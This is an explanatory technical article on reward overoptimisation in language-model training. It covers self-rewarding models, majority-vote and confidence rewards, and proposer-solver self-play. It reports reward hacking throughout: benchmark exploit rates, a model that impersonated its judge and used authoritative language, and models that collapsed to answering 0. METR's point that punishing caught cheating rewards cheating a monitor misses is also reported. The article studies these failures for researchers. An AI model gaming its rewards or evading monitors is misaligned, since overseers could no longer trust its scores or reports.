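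Raw scores also overstate some models' ability more than others'. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In December 2026, the news site InternetUA (2026) reported results for newer models from the AI security company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, exploit rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large could cause a ranking by raw test scores to put the wrong model first.

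### Early stopping, distance penalties and ensembles

The most direct remedy is to stop optimising before the true score falls. In the worked example, that means stopping at 148 answers, but the proxy scores don't show where this point is. Engineers need another measure to find it, such as human ratings of a few checkpoints or a test of the skill that matters. DeepSeek-AI's Codeforces results served as such a measure, falling while the preference reward kept rising. Whenever a checkpoint is chosen by its score, its final result should come from fresh ratings or questions.

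Another common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual form, written here with $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty:

$$R_{\text{train}}(x,y) = R_{\text{proxy}}(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as at the start loses 0.3 points. If $\lambda$ is too large, the model hardly improves, and if it is too small, the true score can still fall. The proxy score can't show which value is right, because it tends to be highest with little or no penalty.

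In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the true score. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

A distance that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method that rewards varied answers instead of penalising distance. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without collapsing immediately, but a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimised at similar distances. The two policies Gao and colleagues compared peaked at nearly the same distance, but that study used a different training method. An engineer who borrows a distance limit from another project should therefore check it against a separate measure.

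*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes using several reward models together. Suppose three models score a good answer 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and score another answer, which exploits an error in the third model, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.5. The exploiting answer wins on average score, 1.0 to 0.7, but loses if each answer is judged by its lowest score, 0.2 to 0.6.

This works only if the reward models make different mistakes. If all three overrate long answers, the lowest score will also be too high, and their agreement will give false confidence. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Choosing how many models to use, and whether to take the average or the minimum, also requires a measure from outside the ensemble.

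Engineers can also collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this, using a 7-billion-parameter model to provide the true score. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best by a wide margin. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over the rounds, though a little remained after the fourth. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds.

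METR warns that penalising coding agents when a monitor catches them cheating during training also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. The monitor's reports would then become less useful for measuring how much the model cheats, because training had optimised against them. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes in the scoring system, then fixing them without punishing the model for getting caught.

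## Language models rewarded by their own judgments

A reward model usually stays fixed while a chatbot trains on its scores. Some methods replace the reward model with rewards that the language model produces itself, typically because human labels are expensive or there is no answer key. These rewards are intrinsic, meaning they depend only on the learner's own state or outputs.

Suppose a model answers a maths question four times and gets 12, 12, 12 and 15. It can turn these answers into rewards in three ways. It can judge each answer, reward the answers that match the most common one, or give more reward to answers it was more confident in, as measured by the probability it assigned to their words. If the correct answer is 15, all three methods could favour 12, because none of them checks the answers against anything outside the model.

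### Grading its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta. They trained it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. They then ran two rounds of the following loop:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The learner writes four answers to each prompt.
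3. The learner grades each answer out of 5, three times over, and averages the grades.
4. The best and worst answers to each prompt form a pair, and a method called direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the learner to favour the better one.

GPT-4, which had no part in the training, compared the learner's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The learner's win rate rose from 9.9% before the first round to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the second. Its answers also became more than twice as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later models. The learner improved little in mathematics and logic, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

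The learner also became better at grading. When it compared two answers, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time without the grading examples and 78.7% with them. The two rounds of self-reward raised this to 81.7%, so most of the improvement came from human labels. The researchers also used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round, so the process didn't depend entirely on the learner's own judgments.

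The learner's own grades would be a poor measure of its progress, because the grader changes every round and may have started giving higher grades to answers of the same quality. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the learner could start to exploit its own grading.

### A test hidden from the judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found that it can. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged whether they were right, without seeing the correct answers. DPO then trained the model to favour answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou also checked the model's answers to new questions against an answer key. The judge never saw this key, and the results were not used in training.

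The main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model with its usual step-by-step reasoning turned off and its answers limited to a short fixed format. This kept accuracy low, so the model gave many wrong answers that the judge might accept. The table shows results on all 1,319 test questions. The first two rows are averages over three runs, and the last row comes from one of those runs.

| | Before | After |
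|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |

When Zhou extended training to five rounds, the judge still accepted about 90% of answers, and accuracy hardly changed. An engineer who saw only the judge's verdicts would think the model had almost mastered the test.

To test whether the judge's reward was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with the same algorithm and questions but rewarded correct answers instead. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy stayed almost the same. So this kind of training inflates the judge's pass rate only when the judge's verdicts are the reward.

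The model's wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that hadn't taken part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

These judges often made the same mistakes, so requiring them to agree gave little protection against rewarding wrong answers. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict of three judges as the training reward, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The wrong answers that the original judge accepted were shorter on average after training, so length doesn't explain the effect.

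### Why low accuracy leaves room for a large gap

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is then $a(1-m) + (1-a)f$. Subtracting $a$ gives the amount by which the judge overstates accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a$$

The gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou compares this limit, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gap after it:

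| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| 4B model, reasoning allowed | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

The largest gap arose with reasoning suppressed, though people don't normally use these models that way for mathematics. At high accuracy, the gap was small or slightly negative. These results don't test the limit, which follows arithmetically from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The limit shows where a large gap is possible, but not whether training will produce one.

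A model that reasons normally can still have low accuracy on a hard task. Zhou had a small model, with reasoning allowed, write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then choose the best. The judge overstated the success rate by 20 percentage points for a single program and by 59 points for the program it chose from 16. The share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. This experiment involved no training. On the maths problems, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers that remained after training, even with reasoning allowed.

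The outcome can also vary between runs. Zhou repeated the maths experiment with Gemma-3-12B and five random seeds. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, but it didn't rise in the other two. One run without an inflated pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a setup is safe.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject answers when uncertain didn't help much. On a 128-question subset, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and counted the model's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout.

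Zhou also trained the model with a version of the reward in which the judge solved the problem before seeing the model's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problems. In the maths experiment, the judge got 93% right, so its answers were almost as good as an answer key. The model it was grading got about 20% right under its restrictions. On the coding problems, answering first cut an 8B judge's overstatement from 38 points to 23, but raised a 1.7B judge's from 59 to 64 because most of its solutions were wrong. The remedy also requires answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

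Other methods have kept judges useful without an answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained against a judge learned to impersonate the judge, use authoritative language and declare problems flawed. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When trained in a debate with a second player, the model took longer to reach peak accuracy but then stayed there.

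*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge designed to report how sure it is. The model gained 4.65 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and the gap between reward and truth remained stable. The judge's reward also helped on 1,758 training problems that the starting model mostly failed, where a substitute for an answer key would be most valuable, but it helped less than an answer key did.

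### Rewarding the most common answer

When a judge solves a problem before grading an answer, it rewards agreement between two attempts. Majority voting extends this to many attempts. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) trains a model on test questions without their answers. The model answers each question many times, and each answer receives a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. *TTRL* reports results close to those from training on the true answers.

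He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what this reward does to a single question. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the current policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$$

The best policy is $\pi^*(y) = \pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is because the objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi'$, and the second is largest when $\pi' = \pi^*$.

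With majority voting, $e^{r/\beta}$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for the most common answer and 1 for every other. If the most common answer has probability $p$ before the update and $p^*$ after it, then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is right. A real training step also raises these odds, but by less.

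For example, suppose a model gives one answer 50% of the time, a second 30% and a third 20%, and each update doubles the odds of the most common one. The table shows how accuracy changes with each update if the 50% answer is correct and if the 30% answer is correct.

| Updates | Average reward | Accuracy if the 50% answer is correct | Accuracy if the 30% answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
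| 1 | 67% | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 12% |
| 3 | 89% | 89% | 7% |
| 5 | 97% | 97% | 2% |

The reward is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. He and colleagues call this process sharpening. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's top answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy overall. Suppose that 60 of 100 questions are like the first case and 40 are like the second. Accuracy starts at 42% and approaches 60% as the model learns to always give the answer that was initially its most common. The reward rises from 50% towards 100%, which greatly overstates the gain in accuracy.

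This calculation treats each question separately, but in a real model, an update for one question also changes the answers to others. That may be why *TTRL* can exceed the accuracy of the majority votes it trains on, though the same effect makes a much worse outcome possible.

### The same answer to every question

A model can earn the highest possible majority-vote reward by giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this happen when they trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on its own majority votes. With each of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on separate competition problems was roughly double its starting accuracy. On the largest set, the 17,398 problems from *DAPO*, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers. It peaked after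 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, and at about the same time the reward jumped and the model began producing nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from a model trained on science questions. When asked how much sugar a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for a wheel's maximum speed, it derived the right formula but again answered 0. Both answers received full reward because all the model's attempts at each question gave the same final answer. The accuracy score for these questions was zero, although the model could still do the working.

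Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, when performance peaks on a small set of questions with known answers. This requires far fewer labels than training on true answers would.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the *DAPO* problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. Majority-vote training at first matched or beat training on true answers. Later, the reward kept rising, but test accuracy fell, as did the share of rewards that matched what an answer key would have given. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per question and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps,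 or about four passes through the problems.

They describe collapse as inevitable, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. In a comparison of four other models, one that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate for the whole run. In a related model without that training, the share of accurate rewards fell to almost zero by step 200. The first model might have collapsed later, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

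He and colleagues also found that, across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote training gained more from ordinary training with true answers. A short majority-vote run could therefore help engineers choose which model to train. The researchers say this test needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate, and measuring that requires the true answers.

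### Confidence as a reward

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for self-certainty, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal, averaged over the answer. The reasoning is that models tend to be less confident about unfamiliar problems, so practising until they are confident should improve them.

He and colleagues compared self-certainty with majority voting and three other measures of confidence. They tuned the settings for each reward separately and found different kinds of failure:

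| Reward | What raises it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Final answers that agree | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from equal | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Few tokens, each of them likely | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Chosen tokens that are likely on average | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about the next token, on average | Repetition |

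The short answers result from multiplying token probabilities. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has an overall probability of 0.37. An answer of 10 tokens at 0.95 scores 0.60, although each token is less probable. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage but favors repetition. After a model has repeated a phrase a few times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so adding more copies raises the average.

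The gradual failures are harder to notice. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that self-certainty can keep rising when reasoning accuracy doesn't. In one example, average self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the best checkpoint to 101.60 at the last. The model checked its work repeatedly but still answered incorrectly.

He and colleagues also tested whether rewarding confidence corrects mistakes. They trained a model separately on each of 25 randomly chosen problems for 100 passes, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training didn't change whether the model's preferred answer was correct, and only made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

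### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical explanation for the success of repeated self-reward. They analyse a learner whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. Their central quantity is

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely answer to prompt $x$. If that answer always has a probability of 4%, $\kappa$ is 25. If the model is always certain, $\kappa$ is 1.

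Fu and colleagues prove that a single round of training can fail if $\kappa$ is large compared with the number of training samples. The effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds, and the remaining chance of failure falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples per round. The proof assumes that the model's confidence in its top answer never drops below some minimum.

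"Failure" here means that the trained model isn't confident enough in its own top answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct. A model that confidently answered 0 to every question would count as a success. The theorem helps explain why self-reward makes models more consistent, which can be useful if their top answers are already good. It doesn't show that the answers get better. It also doesn't directly cover the method of Yuan and colleagues, whose model wrote out a grade instead of using the probability of its answer.

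### Training on a few questions

Majority voting seems to be much safer with small training sets. He and colleagues trained their model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. The model did not collapse on sets of 32 or 128, but it learned to exploit the reward on sets of 512 or more. Across three random seeds, it never collapsed when trained on 32 problems and always did when trained on 512.

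Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. The model trained on 32 problems did stay closer to its starting point, with a KL divergence of 0.057. But the model trained on 512 moved only about twice as far, which is a small gap given how much the two models' outcomes differed.

Small sets suit test-time training, where there are often few questions. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of one competition, accuracy improved on those problems and on a second competition, then levelled off. However, the reward may not track such gains reliably. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a different model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Agreement rose much faster than in training with true answers, without a matching improvement in accuracy.

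One experiment suggests that a model may improve even without correct majority votes. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong. After 100 steps, every majority vote was still wrong, yet accuracy on two separate competitions had improved. The model can't have learned the right answers from these rewards. He et al. cite other research that attributes early gains partly to learning the expected output format, which could also explain the gains here.

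### Adding a second view

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent collapse by taking the labels from a source other than the answers being rewarded. In their first version, a larger model rephrases each question. The learner answers both the original and the rephrased question, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. A learner that gave the same answer to everything, such as 0, would still earn full reward, but they expected the rephrasing to make such shortcuts harder to reach.

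The second version takes its labels from a teacher, a model whose parameters are a slowly changing average of the learner's past and present parameters. A bad behavior that appears suddenly in the learner takes time to appear in the teacher, and until then it receives little reward. The third version combines both ideas.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on about 14,000 *DAPO* problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

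| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Majority vote | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Slow teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| Slow teacher and rephrasing | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

The slow teacher beat plain majority voting on all four tests, but training with true answers worked clearly better on the three harder ones. Some of the improvement on GSM8K probably came from giving answers in the right form, since the untrained model scored only 28% there but 72% on the harder MATH500 problems.

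Rephrasing alone remained stable on one training set but collapsed on the *DAPO* problems, while the slow teacher was stable on both. The accuracy of the teacher's labels rose during training when Zhang and colleagues updated the teacher, but stayed nearly flat when they kept it fixed. Plain majority voting reached a high reward quickly, whereas the reward from the slow teacher rose gradually, as it did with true answers. Choosing between these two methods by their training reward would have favoured majority voting, even though it collapsed.

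*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several other safeguards, including one that activates when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. It notes that these reduce the problem but still depend on the model's own answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that researchers have lacked a formal account of when majority votes are reliable, so it is hard to know in advance how much to trust them.

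Another option is to use evidence from outside the model. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), checking answers with tools can overturn a popular wrong answer that would otherwise gain votes in every round. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu rank training signals by strength, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They find that reported self-improvement tends to follow the same order.

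A model's own verdict can still work well as a reward when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He et al. tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player searches for a way to combine given numbers to reach a target, and a solution can be checked with simple arithmetic. Models that judged their own solutions improved more than models rewarded for confidence. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the learner began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered while the share of correct solutions kept rising. A 1.7B model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two judging prompts. Its base version improved with only one.

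## Language models that set their own training problems

A model that grades its own answers still needs questions, and good ones are expensive to collect. Several recent systems have the model write the questions too, acting as a proposer when it writes them and a solver when it answers them. Some use a single model for both roles, and others train two copies separately.

### The proposer and solver loop

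A typical round goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems, often after seeing earlier ones as examples.
2. A filter discards problems that fail some test, such as programs that crash.
3. The solver attempts each remaining problem several times.
4. A checker compares each attempt with a reference answer.
5. The training algorithm updates the solver to favour answers that matched, and the proposer to favour problems of suitable difficulty.

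The solver's basic reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that count as correct. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, set it to $1-s$, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

$$r = 1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

| Solver's success rate | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
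|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward, Absolute Zero | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Proposer's reward, R-Zero | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The case for aiming at 50% is that right-or-wrong rewards give the solver the strongest learning signal there.

### Why neither curve shows progress

R-Zero's formula is designed to keep the solver's score near 50%. When the solver improves, the proposer gets a higher reward for writing harder problems, which brings the score back down. A weak solver with easy problems and a strong solver with hard ones can both score 50%, so the score alone doesn't show how capable the solver is. Similarly, a chess program that plays its own copy scores about 50% however strong it is.

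The solver's score can also rise because the problems got easier. Suppose a solver gets 90% of easy problems right and 10% of hard ones. If the share of hard problems drops from half to a fifth, its score goes from 50% to 74% although its ability hasn't changed.

Ambiguous problems can make rewards misleading when a vote decides the answer. Some people work out 6 ÷ 2(1 + 2) as 9 and others as 1, depending on whether they divide or multiply first. If a solver gives each answer half the time, the proposer gets the maximum reward under R-Zero's formula. If the solver then learns to answer 9 every time, its own reward rises to 1, even though it has learned only a convention.

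The proposer's reward curve is no better as a measure of progress. A proposer might write a program that scrambles a number through thousands of multiplications and prints whether the result is odd. The program has a definite answer, but a solver that can't do the arithmetic will guess and be right half the time. With problems like this, the proposer could earn an average of 0.5 per problem under Absolute Zero's formula indefinitely while the solver learned nothing. A falling proposer reward may even be a good sign, since it can mean that the solver is improving faster than the problems are getting harder.

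In Absolute Zero, the proposer's and solver's basic rewards add up to 1 on any problem that the solver sometimes solves, so one reward curve is largely the other turned upside down, and plotting both adds little. Neither role gets a reward on a problem that the solver never solves, so the proposer has no incentive to write impossible problems. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point out that this kind of training isn't zero-sum and compare it to a curriculum that the model sets for itself.

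### Answers checked by running code

Absolute Zero's problems are small Python programs. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. For the last type, it sees only half of the examples, but its program has to work on all of them.

For the first two kinds of problem, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output. The reward is grounded because the answer comes from outside the model. The system rejects programs that crash, use unsafe modules, or give different outputs in two runs. Two runs won't catch every program whose output varies. For example, a program that prints one result 90% of the time and another 10% of the time passes the check 82% of the time.

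Zhao and colleagues started each run with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They measured progress with three coding and six maths benchmarks that played no part in the self-play:

| Starting model | Coding average | Maths average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
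| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The maths gains are more surprising, since the models had practised only on code. They are also imprecise, because two of the six maths tests have 30 questions each and the models answered each question once. One answer therefore changes the score on either test by more than three points.

Most of the improvement didn't depend on the proposer's reward. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the 7B base model's overall average was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both the solver and the proposer. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's prompt lowered the average more, to 43.8, perhaps because the new problems were less varied.

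### Answers checked by majority vote

R-Zero trains two separate copies of a model, a proposer that writes maths questions and a solver that answers them, without a program to check the answers. In each round, the proposer trains against a frozen solver and then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. A question is kept if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common answer, and that answer becomes the label for training the solver.

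Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9, though other tables in the paper give the final figure as about 49.1. With an untrained proposer, it reached 45.0. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6 to 53.7, but it reached 52.1 even with an untrained proposer. Two models derived from Llama gained two to three points.

Huang and colleagues also examined the training loop itself. They treated GPT-4o's answers as correct, and in a second analysis used answers from Google's Gemini instead. The table shows results for the 4B model. The second column gives the solver's score on each round's questions before the solver trained on them.

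| Round | Score on new questions | Labels correct, by GPT-4o | Labels correct, by Gemini | Maths average after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 53% | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 45% | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | not reported | 42% | 46.5 |

The score on new questions stayed near one half, as the reward and filter were designed to ensure, while the benchmark average rose. That score is based on 200 questions per round, so differences of a few points mean little. The solver from round 1 scored 59% on the first set of questions and 47% on the third, which shows that the questions got harder.

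Harder questions make the majority vote less reliable, so it makes sense that label accuracy fell. The exact figures are doubtful because GPT-4o and Gemini also make more mistakes on harder questions, and their figures differ by up to 14 points.

Every model size that Huang and colleagues tested eventually got worse. Wrong labels can't fully explain this, because the model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the model with 4 billion was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data may also narrow what a model produces. Results were worse when one model both set and solved the problems. Its benchmark average peaked after the first round, and by round three only a third of its labels were right.

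### Filtering the problems

Absolute Zero and R-Zero choose problems and mark answers differently, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separately varied how problems are chosen and how answers are marked.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained as both proposer and solver to predict what Python programs print. A filter admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without the filter, any response the system could parse as a problem entered the pool.

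The solver's reward was either for matching Python's output or equal to the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. Under the second reward, if ten attempts gave 7 and six gave 8, each 7 earned 0.625 and each 8 earned 0.375. The proposer earned one minus the solver's accuracy, judged against either Python's output or the proposer's own claimed answer.

They repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators and two integer variables. Its programs are deterministic, and the model couldn't have seen the language before.

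| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python accuracy | Tiny-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Checked | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Checked | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Checked | Own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

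Before training, the model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the tiny language. With the filter, even a solver that was never given a true output reached 67% on Python, while all four runs without the filter ended below 1%.

The agreement runs failed the same way majority-vote training does. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy. Without the filter, the gap reached almost 1 within about 200 steps, meaning the solver's attempts nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. At that point the advantages are zero, so there is no training signal to correct the solver.

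Checked rewards appear to have failed because the proposer had started writing programs whose output could change from run to run. For example, a program that turns a set of words into a list can print them in a different order each time Python starts. The checker compares the solver's answer with only one of those orders, so a solver that understood the program perfectly could still be marked wrong. In the tiny language, which can't produce such programs, the solvers with checked rewards stayed near their starting level even without a filter.

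That explains why a solver would stop learning, but it doesn't fully explain a fall from 14% to below 1%, which suggests that the solver also learned something harmful from the bad problems.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability and that no reward they tried is enough without one. The filter's stability may not hold in longer runs, because theirs lasted at most 700 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote runs took about 1,000 to collapse. The finding about rewards may depend on how the proposer is rewarded. The formula that Pu and colleagues give has no exception for problems that the solver never gets right, so an unanswerable program gets the highest reward, whereas Absolute Zero's formula would give it zero.

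The tiny-language test had 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. This makes 58% without the filter hard to distinguish from 60% with it, but the fall to 18% is far too large to be due to chance.

Pu and colleagues also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. When the solver was rewarded for agreeing with itself and the filter was off, the Python run collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used true outputs. They think cleaner problems let the solver learn to agree with itself faster. The effect may not be general, because the same pairing ended with higher accuracy in the tiny language, 38% against 18%.

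### Letting some invalid problems through

In a second experiment on the Python task, Pu and colleagues loosened the filter to varying degrees by admitting each invalid program with a fixed probability, the leak rate. The solver received the agreement reward, with the proposer's own claims as the reference.

Even if a filter wrongly accepts only a small share of invalid programs, they can make up a large part of the training pool. If 90 of every 100 proposed programs are invalid and the filter accepts 5% of those, 4.5 invalid programs enter the pool alongside the 10 valid ones, so nearly a third of the pool is invalid.

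At a 5% leak, the gap between agreement and real accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate output-prediction problems fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. That accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% leak, but it was 0.4% at a 40% leak.

Pu and colleagues also tracked an average over a mix of tests, including easier problems and other kinds of task. At the 40% leak, the model had lost almost all of the skill it was practising, but this average was 32.9%, slightly above its value of 31.3% before training. The average fell below its starting value only at a 70% leak.

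The gap on training problems therefore works as an early warning, but computing it requires the true outputs, and anyone who has those could also use them for the filter.

A 5% leak may be a greater risk to accuracy than these figures suggest. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed the same 5% leak. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strictly filtered run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 42%, compared with 67% for the strictly filtered run. Either a late leak does more damage than an early one, or single runs at this leak rate vary widely.

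Even with a strict filter, the solver improved quickly for only 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 as it reused old problems, and then stopped improving. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering the pool.

### Valid problems that teach little

A filter can confirm that a problem has a definite answer without showing that solving it is useful. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They gave a 7B model 3,323 theorems to prove and had a second copy, the proposer, write easier, related theorems as stepping stones. A third copy, the guide, scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity.

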